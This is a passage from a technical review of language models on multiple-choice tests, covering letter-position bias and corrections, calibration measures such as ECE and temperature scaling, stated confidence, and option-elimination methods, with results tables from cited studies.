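| Trained, direct answer | 31.0 | 54.1 | 86.5 | 89.9 | 66.5 | 77.9 |
| Trained, reasoning first | 32.1 | 57.2 | 89.3 | 92.9 | 67.9 | 81.9 |

The paper's main results compare the bottom row with the top one, so part of the gain comes from reasoning rather than training. Training itself still raised consistency by 3 to 9 points when the model reasoned first, and by 7 to 14 when it answered directly.

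Much of this improvement would have come from any reinforcement learning on such questions. The model was trained on MMLU's training questions, and an ordinary version of the method, with no reward for consistency, reached a PPA of 92.1% on ARC-Challenge and 77.9% on TinyMMLU. The new parts added 0.8 points on ARC-Challenge and 4.0 on TinyMMLU.

When the researchers rotated only the letters and left the options in place, the trained model's accuracy on ARC-Challenge was 80.7%, compared with 89.3% in the usual layout. The model had learned to handle options that change position in a list labelled A to D, which is what most tests need, but not to ignore labels in general.

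Other methods change how the model works internally. PINE and RoToR alter the attention rules or position numbers that give the model information about order, and UniBias switches off attention heads and other components that seem to cause the bias. In tests by Zheng, Yuan and colleagues, UniBias raised Llama's PPA on ARC-Challenge from 82.5% to 90.0%, but correction again hurt a model with little bias, lowering Qwen3-32B's PPA from 97.2% to 95.8%.

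### What each method needs, and models that reason first

The choice of method often depends on what access the tester has. The passes below are for a four-option question.

| Method | What the tester needs | Passes per question |
|---|---|---|
| All orderings | Letter probabilities, or only letters for a vote | 24 |
| Cyclic shifts | Letter probabilities, or only letters for a vote | 4 |
| One order and its reverse | Letter probabilities | 2 |
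| PriDe, 5% sample | Letter probabilities | 1.15 |
| Contextual calibration | Letter probabilities | 1, plus a few empty prompts |
| *SCOPE* | Letters and the answer key | 1, plus 1,000 empty prompts per model |
| Fine-tuning | The model's weights and training questions | 1 after training |

OpenAI's interface didn't return letter probabilities for gpt-3.5-turbo, so the PriDe researchers estimated them from 100 sampled answers to each prompt. PriDe lowered the model's RStd on MMLU from 5.5 to 2.8 and raised its accuracy by less than one percentage point.

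When a model reasons before answering, each pass requires a whole chain of thought, so sampling on that scale is rarely worthwhile. Dividing by a letter prior also makes less sense, because the letter mostly reflects a choice made in the reasoning. Each order of the options may lead to different reasoning, which would change the beliefs that PriDe assumes are fixed.

A majority vote over different option orders still works, because it needs only the final letters, but the benefit may have little to do with order. Ok and colleagues gave three OpenAI models 535 MMLU questions and had them reply with one letter. They compared two runs with the options in the same order to two runs with the options in different orders. GPT-6.1 Sol's answers differed on 1.7% of questions in the same order and 1.6% in different orders. The figures were 6.2% and 6.7% for GPT-5.6 Terra, and 16.8% and 21.0% for GPT-6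 Luna. Only Luna was clearly more likely to change its answer when the options moved. For the other two, a vote over different orders would mainly smooth out random variation, just like a vote over repeated identical prompts.

Anyone who plans to ask a question several times should still shuffle the options each time. Shuffling requires no extra queries and protects against preferences that appear only in some settings, such as GPT-5.2's on Chinese questions.

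## How well letter probabilities match the chance of being right

If a model gives the letter B a probability of 0.8, this can be read as an 80% chance that option B is right only if the model is calibrated, meaning that about 80% of the answers it gives with this probability are right. An accurate model can still be poorly calibrated. Calibration matters to anyone who acts on single answers, for instance by passing the doubtful ones to a person.

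Researchers use "confidence" for three quantities. Letter confidence is the probability the model assigns to the chosen letter as the next token. Sampled confidence is the share of replies that give the most common answer when the model is asked the same question many times. Stated confidence is a number or phrase that the model writes, such as "90%". The three can differ widely for the same model and question.

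### Expected calibration error

To measure calibration, a tester sorts a model's answers into bins by confidence, then compares the average confidence in each bin with the share of its answers that are right. If bin $B_m$ contains $|B_m|$ of the $N$ answers, the expected calibration error is

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\big|\text{accuracy}(B_m) - \text{confidence}(B_m)\big|.$$

Here is an invented example with 100 questions and three bins:

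| Confidence | Questions | Average confidence | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 to 1 | 50 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.15 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 30 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| Below 0.6 | 20 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.10 |

The ECE is 0.5 × 0.15 + 0.3 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.125. The model is overconfident in the top two bins and underconfident in the lowest one, but ECE ignores the direction of a gap. Average confidence (0.765) minus overall accuracy (0.68) is 0.085, so the model is overconfident overall, although opposite errors partly cancel in this calculation.

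ECE values from different studies are often not comparable. Some researchers use bins of equal width, and others put an equal number of answers in each bin. Some count only the chosen option's probability, while others count every option's. Suppose a model is completely certain of every answer and gets 70% of four-option questions right. Its ECE is 0.30 if only the chosen options count and 0.15 if all four do, because the three rejected options have smaller gaps between their probability and how often they are right.

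A model can have a low expected calibration error (ECE) even when its confidence doesn't help identify wrong answers. For example, a model that gave every answer a confidence of 0.70 and was right 70% of the time would have an ECE of zero. Testing whether confidence separates right answers from wrong ones requires a measure of ranking, such as AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one.

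### Raw and normalised letter confidence

Suppose a model gives A a probability of 0.30, B 0.10, C 0.06 and D 0.04, with the other 0.50 on tokens such as "The" and "Sure". Its raw confidence in A is 0.30. Its normalised confidence divides this by the total for the four letters:

$$\frac{0.30}{0.30+0.10+0.06+0.04} = 0.60.$$

If the model is right on 60% of such questions, its normalised confidence is perfectly calibrated and its raw confidence is 0.30 too low. The model chooses A either way, so normalising affects calibration but not accuracy.

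Researchers use the name ECE whether they calculate it from raw or normalised confidence. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026) calculated it both ways for five instruction-tuned models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, on five tests with five prompts each. The two values differed by 0.149 on average, and by more than 0.20 in 24% of the 125 combinations of model, test and prompt. In the most extreme case, Mistral-7B had an ECE of 0.891 with raw confidence and 0.066 with normalised confidence. Part of the average difference arose because the study used one rule to identify the model's answer and another to mark it. With one rule for both, the average difference was 0.114.

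Karmakar and Chatterjee recommend normalised confidence for comparing studies. It better measures how the model divides its probability between the options, though the letters' total probability is worth reporting too.

### Calibration in base models

Base models can be well calibrated in the labelled format, as Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) found in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*. They tested four of Anthropic's base models, with 800 million, 3 billion, 12 billion and 52 billion parameters, on all the multiple-choice tasks in BIG-Bench, a large and varied collection. They also used MMLU, TruthfulQA (common misconceptions), QuALITY (long reading passages) and LogiQA (logic). The prompt labelled the options "(A)", "(B)" and so on. The largest models' letter probabilities roughly matched how often the options were right, even on LogiQA, which was difficult for the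 models.

Kadavath and colleagues thought it crucial for the model to see the options. Without the list, the model splits its probability between wordings of the same answer, such as "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president", so the probability of any one wording is a poor guide to how sure the model is.

BIG-Bench's default prompt lists the options after the word "choice:" and requires the model to write out the answer in full. Calibration was worse with this prompt than with letters, possibly because a letter is a single token and a written answer usually isn't. Wiegreffe and colleagues found that, for capable models, most of the gain in accuracy comes from listing the options rather than from the letters. Letters seem to matter more for calibration.

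Calibration improved with model size in almost all cases, and it also improved when the prompt included five solved examples. Across the BIG-Bench tasks, a model's accuracy on a task did not predict its calibration on that task. Replacing one option with "none of the above" made calibration much worse.

#### Why predicting the next token can produce calibration

The way base models learn gives them a reason to be calibrated. Training lowers a loss, which for each token is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Suppose the training text contains many two-option questions on which the model gives its preferred letter a probability of 0.70, and that letter is right 60% of the time. The average loss on these letters is

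$$-0.6\ln 0.7 - 0.4\ln 0.3 \approx 0.696.$$

Lowering the probability from 0.70 to 0.60 would reduce the loss to about 0.673, the lowest value any fixed probability can achieve here.

In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) proved a theorem based on this idea. A model's confidence in its top answers is perfectly calibrated exactly when no such adjustment, based on the model's confidence, would lower its loss. To conclude that real base models are calibrated, they must also assume that training finds the improvements that are easy to learn. They consider this assumption plausible and have partial theoretical support for it, but no proof.

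An adjustment is easy to learn only if the model can predict, before it starts to reply, how likely it is to give each answer. This is simple when the whole reply is a letter, but much harder when the answer depends on a long calculation that the model hasn't written yet. The theory therefore gives no reason to expect calibration after a chain of thought. It also gives no reason to expect calibration in models that developers have trained further on human preferences, because that training lowers a different loss.

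### Uncertainty about the answer and about the format

A low letter probability can reflect doubt about the answer or a tendency to start the reply with something else. He, Cui and colleagues (2023) separated these two kinds of uncertainty in *Investigating Uncertainty Calibration of Aligned Language Models under the Multiple-Choice Setting*. Let $x$ be the prompt and $F$ the event that the reply starts directly with a choice. Then

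$$P(\text{A}\mid x) = P(\text{A}\mid x, F)\times P(F\mid x).$$

In the example above, the product is 0.60 × 0.50 = 0.30. The first factor reflects the model's uncertainty about the answer, and the second reflects its uncertainty about the format. For single-letter replies, the second factor is the total probability of the option letters, and the first is the letter's share of that total, which is the normalised confidence.

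He et al. compared Llama and Llama 2 base models with their tuned versions, Vicuna and Llama-2-Chat, on seven tests. They used raw letter probabilities and two label styles, "A" and "(A)". With "A" labels and no examples in the prompt, the base models gave the letters a low total probability and were underconfident. Adding five examples raised that total and greatly reduced the calibration error, mainly because the examples showed the format.

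The style "(A)" removes much of the problem even when the prompt has no examples. The prompt ends in "Answer: (", so the model is past the point where it might have started with "The" or "Sure". In the example, the bracket would have had a probability of 0.50, and A would have a probability of about 0.60 after it. The tester can read these probabilities separately, at successive tokens. With this style, the base models' confidence and ECE changed much less when He and colleagues added examples. Normalising the plain letters would probably have had a similar effect, so part of the underconfidence they found came from using raw probabilities.

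#### When more examples make calibration worse

Examples don't always improve calibration. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *A Study on the Calibration of In-context Learning*, varied their number from zero to eight and found that calibration often got worse before it got better. These are their results for the base model LLaMA-30B on two multiple-choice datasets:

| Examples | OpenBookQA, accuracy | OpenBookQA, ECE | CommonsenseQA, accuracy | CommonsenseQA, ECE |
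|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 38.6 | 0.036 | 35.6 | 0.048 |
| 1 | 56.1 | 0.231 | 58.9 | 0.232 |
| 2 | 60.4 | 0.255 | 60.8 | 0.290 |
| 4 | 64.8 | 0.206 | 64.4 | 0.283 |
| 8 | 66.2 | 0.191 | 65.3 | 0.289 |

On OpenBookQA, the error peaked at two examples and then fell, but stayed far higher than with no examples. On CommonsenseQA, it hardly fell.

A difference in set-up may explain why this result seems to contradict Kadavath and colleagues. On these datasets, Zhang and colleagues used examples with written explanations, so the model explained its reasoning before answering. The first example therefore introduced both the format and the reasoning, and the reasoning may have caused most of the increase in calibration error. The low error without examples also doesn't mean the model answered well, since a model that is unsure of everything and usually wrong can be well calibrated.

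The text classification tasks, which had no written reasoning, gave mixed results. On SST-2, which asks whether a film review is positive, ECE rose from 0.083 to 0.163 with one example and fell back to 0.080 with eight. On the news dataset AG News, one example lowered ECE from 0.261 to 0.043. Adding examples can therefore harm calibration even without reasoning, but the large errors on the multiple-choice datasets aren't good evidence about models that reply directly with a letter.

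### What post-training does to letter confidence

Developers turn a base model into a chatbot through post-training, which usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, where the model learns to imitate good replies. A second stage trains it to produce replies people prefer, either by reinforcement learning or by direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the model directly on pairs of better and worse replies.

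He and colleagues found that the tuned models were overconfident in both label styles, with and without examples. As model size increased, the tuned models' advantage in accuracy shrank or disappeared, but their calibration remained clearly worse. When the researchers followed two 7-billion-parameter models through post-training, calibration worsened at different stages. A Llama model's confidence on MMLU rose throughout, while a Mistral model's stayed the same during supervised fine-tuning and rose sharply during DPO. Nakkiran and colleagues later measured sampled confidence on open-ended questions in closely related Mistral models and found the same contrast. The version with only supervised fine-tuning was fairly well calibrated, and the DPO version was not.

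To find out what kind of training does this, He and colleagues trained Llama 7B on the simple word-matching task from Lieberum and colleagues. They trained one set of models only to start the reply in the right format, another only to choose the right letter, and a third to do both. They then tested all three sets on MMLU.

Models trained on the format were about as well calibrated on MMLU as the base model given examples. Training on the letter made them overconfident, most of all with DPO. The training questions had nothing to do with MMLU subjects such as law or medicine, so the models had apparently learned to give one letter a high probability whatever the subject. He et al. suggest that post-training should concentrate on format, but acknowledge that nobody knows how to separate format from content in ordinary conversations, where no bracket marks the boundary.

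#### Six newer pairs of models

Tuned models also usually receive prompts in a chat format, with markers for the user's and the assistant's turns. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, tested whether this format caused the poor calibration. They ran the tuned models on MMLU with both the chat format and the plain prompt used for the base models.

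| Model | Base, accuracy | Base, ECE | Tuned, plain prompt, ECE | Tuned, chat format, accuracy | Tuned, chat format, ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.8 | 0.066 | 0.118 | 69.1 | 0.167 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74.0 | 0.057 | 0.080 | 79.3 | 0.109 |
| Qwen3 4B | 67.7 | 0.043 | 0.240 | 73.0 | 0.242 |
| Qwen3 30B | 81.4 | 0.040 | 0.113 | 83.2 | 0.137 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49.5 | 0.062 | 0.384 | 58.1 | 0.421 |
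| Gemma 3 27B | 73.0 | 0.103 | 0.223 | 74.5 | 0.245 |

Post-training raised expected calibration error (ECE) by 0.131 on average, and the chat format added another 0.027. Accuracy rose by about 5 points in total, but the models' confidence rose much more.

The paper describes these ECE values as covering all four options, but some are too high for that. A model completely certain of every answer, with as many errors as Gemma 3 4B, would have an ECE of about 0.21 across all options and 0.42 for the chosen option alone. The reported figure is 0.42, so the calculation probably included only the chosen option. If so, the tuned Gemma models and Qwen3 4B are close to the maximum possible overconfidence, because their ECE nearly equals their share of wrong answers, which means they give almost every chosen letter a probability near 1.

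### Temperature scaling

A tester can reduce overconfidence without retraining the model by flattening its letter probabilities. Temperature scaling raises each probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales the results:

$$p_k^{(T)} = \frac{p_k^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}.$$

A temperature $T$ above 1 moves the probabilities closer together. With $T = 2.5$, probabilities of 0.90, 0.05, 0.03 and 0.02 become about 0.56, 0.18, 0.14 and 0.12. The letters' ranking by probability stays the same, so the model's answer doesn't change.

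Kadavath and colleagues tested the calibration of versions of their models trained by reinforcement learning from human preferences. These models looked badly miscalibrated, but setting the temperature to 2.5 largely corrected the problem on three tests. The researchers took this as a sign that good calibration can survive some kinds of post-training, but warned that more intensive training might cause distortions that no temperature could remove.

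One temperature doesn't suit every task. For Llama-2-Chat 70B, He and colleagues estimated values between 1.25 for OpenBookQA and 3.62 for a test of toxic comments, with 2.27 for MMLU. The lower value would turn the 0.90 in the example into 0.82, and the higher one into 0.46. Subjects within MMLU also differ. These are the model's ECE values for three of them:

| MMLU subject | No correction | $T = 2.5$ | Temperature fitted to the subject |
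|---|---|---|---|
| Professional law | 0.313 | 0.077 | 0.048 |
| High-school psychology | 0.055 | 0.157 | 0.047 |
| High-school biology | 0.086 | 0.146 | 0.190 |

The model was badly overconfident about law, so flattening its probabilities helped. In psychology, its high confidence was mostly justified, and a temperature of 2.5 made it underconfident.

With only five questions per task, He and colleagues fitted a temperature by choosing the $T$ that brought the tuned model's letter probabilities closest to the base model's on those questions. This avoids estimating accuracy from five answers. It improved calibration on all seven tests, although calibration got worse on some MMLU subjects, such as biology. The method requires access to a well-calibrated base model, and companies that sell access to a chatbot often don't provide the base model.

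Temperature scaling can also fail when a model is overconfident in one range and underconfident in another, because it makes every answer less confident or every answer more confident. Zhang and colleagues found that it hardly helped Llama 2 7B, a base model, on four text classification tasks. With one example in the prompt, the model's expected calibration error (ECE) on SST-2 was 0.223, and the best of three ways to fit a temperature reduced it only to 0.176. They lowered it to 0.004 with a method that fits a correction, sorts the results into bins and replaces each confidence with its bin's average. This method needs questions with known answers.

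### Letter probabilities after written reasoning

When a model reasons before it answers, the probability of the final letter can mainly reflect the conclusion the model has just written. Suppose a model answers the question about the man who wants to be under water ten times. Six of its chains of thought end with "so a whirlpool bath is best" and four with "so a puddle will do". If the model then gives the matching letter a probability of 0.99 each time, letter confidence is 0.99 even in the four wrong replies. Sampled confidence in the bath, the share of replies that choose it, is 0.6.

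The two are related by the rule of total probability. If $r$ is a chain of thought,

$$P(\text{B}\mid x) = \sum_r P(r\mid x)\,P(\text{B}\mid x, r).$$

After the model has written one chain of reasoning $r$ for a question $x$, the probability of the letter B is $P(\text{B}\mid x, r)$, which mainly measures whether B follows from that chain. The share of sampled chains that end in B estimates $P(\text{B}\mid x)$, which includes the model's uncertainty about which argument it will produce.

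*The Cost of Reasoning* (Welch, Konuk and Smith, 2026) used the prediction rejection ratio to measure how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones in models that answer questions about images. The ratio is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0 for a random one. The table shows results for Qwen3-VL-8B, with agreement measured over ten samples. MMMU-Pro is a multiple-choice test with expert-level questions, and the other three tests are not purely multiple-choice.

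| Test | Answer probability, direct | Answer probability, after reasoning | Agreement, direct | Agreement, after reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro | 0.45 | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.43 |
| MathVista (mathematics) | 0.43 | 0.22 | 0.35 | 0.68 |
| OK-VQA (general knowledge) | 0.53 | 0.24 | 0.44 | 0.48 |
| Oxford-IIIT Pet (breeds) | 0.71 | 0.23 | 0.53 | 0.26 |

When the model answered directly, the answer's probability predicted correctness better than agreement did on all four tests. After reasoning, agreement was the better predictor on all four, though only slightly for pets, where reasoning also lowered accuracy. On MMMU-Pro, reasoning raised accuracy from 38% to 46% but made the letter probability much less useful for finding errors.

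An experiment on OK-VQA supports the explanation that the reasoning reveals the answer. The researchers took 3,900 replies whose reasoning mentioned the final answer, masked each mention, and recalculated the answer's probability. The answers stayed the same, but the ratio rose from 0.14 to 0.48, close to the 0.50 for direct answers. Masking the same number of random tokens raised it only to 0.21. Longer chains of reasoning went with lower confidence, so length did not cause the high confidence.

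When a model reasons before answering, an answer that 60% of its samples agree on is generally more likely to be right than one with 40%, but its chance of being right could be well above or below 60%. Nakkiran and colleagues measured this agreement with 50 replies per question, in more than 650 combinations of model, prompt style and open-ended test. Base models were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence, but underconfident when they reasoned through maths problems. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, their most common answer was almost always right even when it made up only a modest majority of the samples. Instruction-tuned models that reasoned were also underconfident on GSM8K, but overconfident on a harder set of problems.

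### Confidence that the model states

For many commercial models, stated confidence is the only measure of confidence available from a single reply. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) asked 11 models to reason briefly, choose an answer and give the probability that it was right. On multiple-choice questions, the models gave a probability for every option. Across the whole study, their stated confidence in their chosen answers averaged 88%, and they were right 79% of the time.

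This average conceals large differences between tests. Three of the tests had lettered options, and their averages over the 11 models, calculated from the paper's results, are as follows:

| Test | Accuracy | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| SciQ (science) | 96% | 91% |
| SAT English | 94% | 82% |
| LSAT analytical reasoning | 59% | 84% |

The models were underconfident on the two easy tests and very overconfident on the hard one. Psychologists call this pattern in people the hard-easy effect. It arises whenever confidence changes less than accuracy as questions get harder. On the LSAT questions, four models, including DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, were right at least 95% of the time. The other seven averaged 37% accuracy and 78% stated confidence.

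Reasoning models' stated confidence may be more informative, but the clearest figures come from LifeEval, a task without lettered options. A model guesses the age at which a person will die and states the chance that its guess is within a given number of years. The correlation between stated confidence and the true probability, calculated from American life tables, averaged 0.94 for the five reasoning models and 0.48 for the other six. Some of the difference may come from memory of the life tables. Another model checked the replies and found strong evidence of specific life-table figures in at least half of those from three of the reasoning models. It is unknown how well these correlations carry over to exam questions.

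Michael and colleagues also compared stated confidence with letter probabilities for GPT-4o and two Llama models. The two measures were similarly well calibrated, though stated confidence was often slightly better. The letter probabilities tended to be higher, but the models had already written their reasoning, which may have inflated those probabilities.

Small models that answer without reasoning can show the opposite pattern. On MMLU-Pro, Karmakar and Chatterjee's five models were right on only 16% to 29% of questions, but their average stated confidence was 60 to 78 percentage points higher than their accuracy. Their stated confidence had an ECE of 0.61 to 0.78, compared with 0.09 to 0.50 for normalised letter confidence. On easier tests, neither measure was consistently better calibrated. Stated confidence can also be missing. With one prompt, Mistral-7B gave a readable number in fewer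 than 5% of replies on three of the five tests.

#### Whose answer it is

Stated confidence also depends on who appears to have given the answer. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues showed models a question with an answer, placed either in the assistant's earlier reply or in the user's message, and asked how likely the answer was to be right. When the models gave a percentage, their confidence was 18 points higher on average for answers in the assistant's reply, and ECE was higher by 0.179. With verbal ratings from "very low" to "very high", the difference was 27 points. GPT-5.2 showed the same bias, with a difference of 11 points when it gave percentages.

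The researchers call this ownership bias, but the models had not chosen most of these answers, because the experiment put each of the four options into the assistant's reply in turn. The models may have treated an answer's presence in their earlier reply as a sign that there was a good reason for it. In the same test, the percentages and ratings for a question's four options added up to far more than 100%, even when the answers came from the user.

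One way to reduce a model's overconfidence is to copy its answer into a new user message before asking how confident it is. This takes one more request and doesn't require access to probabilities. Some overconfidence remains, so a tester who needs a reliable percentage still has to check the model's stated confidence on questions with known answers.

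## Prompts that make a model compare or eliminate options

A prompt that lists the options lets a model compare them, and Robinson and colleagues gave this as a reason for using labels in 2022. The model could still judge each option separately and reply with the letter of the best one. Experiments on models' internals suggest that some models at least begin this way, marking each option as good or bad as soon as it ends. To make the model compare options, a tester can tell it to argue for or against every option, show it two options at a time, or remove the options that look weakest and ask again with the shorter list.

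Models that reason before answering often compare options without being told to. In an example from *Inclusion-of-Thoughts* (Ghasemi Madani, Han and colleagues, 2026), Olmo-2-7B was asked what a cactus stem stores and told only to reason step by step. It considered fruit, liquid, food and spines in turn before choosing liquid. An explicit procedure therefore has to do better than ordinary chain of thought, and should do so with about the same amount of computation, since most of these procedures query the model at least twice.

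### When elimination pays

Let $a$ be the model's accuracy on the full list, $s$ the share of questions on which the right option survives elimination, and $a'$ the accuracy on the shorter list for those questions. The final accuracy is $s \times a'$, so elimination pays only when

$$s \times a' > a.$$

Suppose a model answers 60% of questions correctly without eliminating options. If elimination keeps the right option on 90% of questions and the model then picks it on 70% of those, the final accuracy is 63%. If elimination keeps it on only 80%, the same 70% rate gives 56%, which is below the original 60%.

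The rise from 60% to 70% also overstates the effect of the shorter list. Most procedures never remove the model's first choice, so all the questions it got right the first time are among the 90% that survive. Its accuracy on that 90% was already 60/90, or 66.7%, so the shorter list raised it by about 3 points.

A model that removes options itself gains no new information, so it isn't obvious why a shorter list should help. *Exclusion of Thought* (Fu, Qin and colleagues, 2025) first removed wrong options using the answer key. On GSM8K-MC, a four-option version of the GSM8K maths problems, removing two wrong options raised Llama-3-8B-Instruct's accuracy from 35.6% to 57.2%. But a model that could solve 14% of the problems and guessed on the rest would go from about 36% to 57%, so better odds of guessing right are enough to explain this gain. Those better odds came from the answer key, which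 a model working alone doesn't have.

Distraction is a more promising explanation. When Fu and colleagues added two clearly wrong options to each question, the same model's accuracy fell from 82.4% to 80.9% on ARC and by a similar or larger amount on the other four tests. If bad options distract the model, removing them should raise its accuracy slightly.

### Process of Elimination

Ma and Du (2023), in *PoE*, proposed a two-step method called Process of Elimination:

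1. List all the options under letters and score each option by its letter's probability.
2. Eliminate every option whose score is below the average.
3. Replace the text of each eliminated option with the word "MASK" in brackets, and tell the model to ignore those options.
4. Score the letters again and choose the best remaining option.

They tested it without solved examples on FLAN-T5-XL, an instruction-tuned model with 3 billion parameters, using 100 questions from each of eight tasks. They then had FLAN-T5-XL eliminate options for ChatGPT (gpt-3.5-turbo), which made the final choice. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

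| Task | FLAN-T5, labels | FLAN-T5, elimination | ChatGPT, labels | ChatGPT, elimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ANLI | 57.8 | 55.0 | 40.2 | 44.6 |
| CommonsenseQA | 87.2 | 89.2 | 75.0 | 77.0 |
| Social IQa | 79.0 | 82.0 | 72.6 | 71.2 |
| Logical deduction | 39.8 | 53.6 | 37.6 | 38.0 |
| Ambiguous pronouns | 67.8 | 67.4 | 48.8 | 42.6 |
| Conceptual combinations | 60.2 | 72.2 | 79.6 | 66.8 |
| Strange stories | 74.0 | 76.6 | 79.4 | 82.8 |
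| Symbol interpretation | 25.4 | 25.2 | 2.0 | 19.4 |

FLAN-T5 gained most from elimination on logical deduction and conceptual combinations, so Ma and Du suggested that elimination suits logical reasoning. They tested this on eight more tasks. FLAN-T5 gained 7 to 19 points on the four logical tasks and lost 2 to 6 on the four that depend on common sense or social knowledge. Some of these tasks are very small. The scores on logical arguments, 50.0% and 68.8%, match 16 and 22 correct answers out of 32.

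The ChatGPT results count against the theory. On conceptual combinations, a gain of 12 points became a loss of 12.8, and the gain on logical deduction almost vanished. ChatGPT's largest gain, from 4.8% to 50.4%, was on a task about coloured objects, where the much smaller FLAN-T5 had scored 53.8% with ordinary labels. ChatGPT probably failed to give readable answers to the first prompt, and the elimination prompt happened to fix that.

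Ma and Du also tried removing only the lowest-scoring option. The correct option remained on 91.9% of questions and final accuracy was 68.7%, so FLAN-T5 chose correctly on about 75% of the questions where that option remained. Most errors came from the final choice rather than the elimination.

### Elimination by letter probability

A letter preference can distort elimination, because a model biased against the letter D will tend to eliminate whatever option D labels. In *Option-ID Based Elimination For Multiple Choice Questions*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2025) therefore use PriDe to estimate the model's preference for each letter, and divide each letter's probability by that estimate before eliminating any options. They also delete the weak options and relabel the rest, so that D becomes C if C was deleted.

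One elimination rule removes the least probable option, asks the model again, and repeats until one option remains. Another removes every option whose log-probability is below the average, then asks once more. Averaging log-probabilities sets a lower cutoff than averaging probabilities, so it may remove fewer options. If the four letters have probabilities of 0.70, 0.20, 0.08 and 0.02, the ordinary average is 0.25 and only the first option would survive. The average log-probability corresponds to a probability of 0.12, so the first two survive.

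The table shows the average accuracy of six Gemma and Qwen2.5 models with 9 to 32 billion parameters on 1,000 questions per dataset. All three methods use the correction for letter preference.

| Dataset | Options | No elimination | Below average removed | One removed at a time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TimeDial (times in dialogues) | 3 | 84.4 | 85.2 | 84.9 |
| Arithmetic | 7 | 69.6 | 75.9 | 76.1 |
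| Proverbs that fit a story | 10 | 70.0 | 72.1 | 72.0 |
| MMLU-Pro | 10 | 46.3 | 48.9 | 48.2 |

The gains are small outside arithmetic. In the arithmetic questions, some of the wrong options are words like "house" and "Banana", but even there the size of Qwen2.5-14B's gain depends on the baseline. It scored 85.3% with elimination, which is 6.3 points above its score with corrected letters (79.0%) but only 1.2 points above its score using cloze scoring with division (84.1%).

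Without the correction, elimination lowered Qwen2.5-14B's arithmetic score from 74.2% to 65.1%. When Zhu and colleagues put every right answer at A, uncorrected elimination raised the score from 92.9% to 98.9%.

Deleting options also worked better than masking them. Deletion scored 5 to 7 points higher under the below-average rule in all four combinations of two models and two datasets, and masking scored lower than no elimination in three of the four. Zhu and colleagues think the model still assigns some probability to the letters of masked options. Ma and Du had found almost no difference between deletion and masking, so the effect may vary by model.

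Zhu and colleagues also cite as evidence that the right letter's probability usually rose after elimination, but this would happen even if elimination were useless, because fewer letters then share the same total. A more serious problem is that the method uses an extra pass and the baseline doesn't. To justify that pass, elimination has to beat other uses of it, such as showing the same options in reverse order, and they didn't test this. They also left chain of thought for future work, although a model that can write out its working has little need to eliminate wrong answers to a multiplication problem.

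### Narrowing the list with conformal prediction

The elimination rules so far don't control how often they remove the right option. Conformal prediction is a statistical method that sets this rate in advance, using calibration questions with known answers. The tester records the right option's score on each question, such as its letter probability, and picks a threshold that about 95% of these scores reach. On a new question, the tester keeps every option whose score reaches the threshold.

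Suppose a model scores the right option in each of 100 calibration questions, and the fifth-lowest of these scores is 0.04. In the question about the man who wants to be under water, the model gives the whirlpool bath 0.60, the puddle 0.37 and the bucket 0.03. The bucket is eliminated because its score is below 0.04. If the new question comes from the same source as the calibration questions, the score of its right option is equally likely to rank anywhere among the 101 scores. The right option therefore has a 5/101 chance, or about 5%, of scoring below the cutoff and being eliminated.

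This holds no matter how poor the scores are, though poor scores leave longer lists. It holds only on average, so the right option may stay on the list less often for hard questions than for easy ones.

Vishwakarma, Mishler and colleagues (2025), in *Monty Hall and Optimized Conformal Prediction to Improve Decision-Making with LLMs*, relabel the options left after elimination and ask the model again. If one option, none or all of them are left, they keep the first answer. They compare letter probabilities with scores from a small neural network trained to produce short lists of options.

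They tested Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Phi-3-mini and a version of Gemma-2-9B on MMLU, TruthfulQA and ToolAlpaca. In ToolAlpaca, the model picks the right software tool for a job. They made versions of each dataset with 4, 10 and 15 options. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, averaged from their results over the nine combinations of model and dataset.

| Options | Letter probabilities | Trained scores | Range with trained scores |
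|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.0 | +0.4 | −0.9 to +2.0 |
| 10 | +1.5 | +2.9 | +0.5 to +4.3 |
| 15 | +1.9 | +3.0 | +0.3 to +7.2 |

The method has almost no effect with the usual four options. On MMLU with letter probabilities, an average of 2.2 to 2.9 options remained after elimination, and the models were no better at choosing among them. The largest gain was in Llama-3's accuracy at choosing among 15 tools, which rose from 81.4% to 88.7%.

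The tester can change the 95% target. A higher target hardly shortens the lists, while a lower one removes more right answers than the shorter lists help the model find. Vishwakarma and colleagues found that accuracy typically rose and then fell as they lowered the target, as the formula for elimination predicts.

The paper's title compares this to the Monty Hall problem, in which a game-show host opens a door that hides no prize and the contestant may switch. The host, however, knows where the prize is. The conformal threshold contains some outside information, because it comes from questions with known answers, but it doesn't indicate which option is right on the current question.

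### Asking for the wrong option

A tester could also ask the model directly which option is wrong. With two options, this should be as easy as asking which is right, since either answer determines the other. Balepur, Palta and Rudinger (2023), in *It's Not Easy Being Wrong*, tested this on GPT-3.5 and three sizes each of LLaMA-2 and Falcon. They took 500 questions from each of four datasets, kept the right option and one wrong option for each question, and put ten solved examples in every prompt, with or without written reasoning.

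Every model was less accurate on every dataset when it had to pick the wrong option. Models with 7 or 13 billion parameters often did worse than guessing, which suggests that they were still picking the right option despite the ten examples. The gap was smaller for larger models.

The next table shows how often, in percent, the two prompts led to the same conclusion. The second number in each cell is how often the ordinary prompt led to the same conclusion twice when Balepur and colleagues ran it again.

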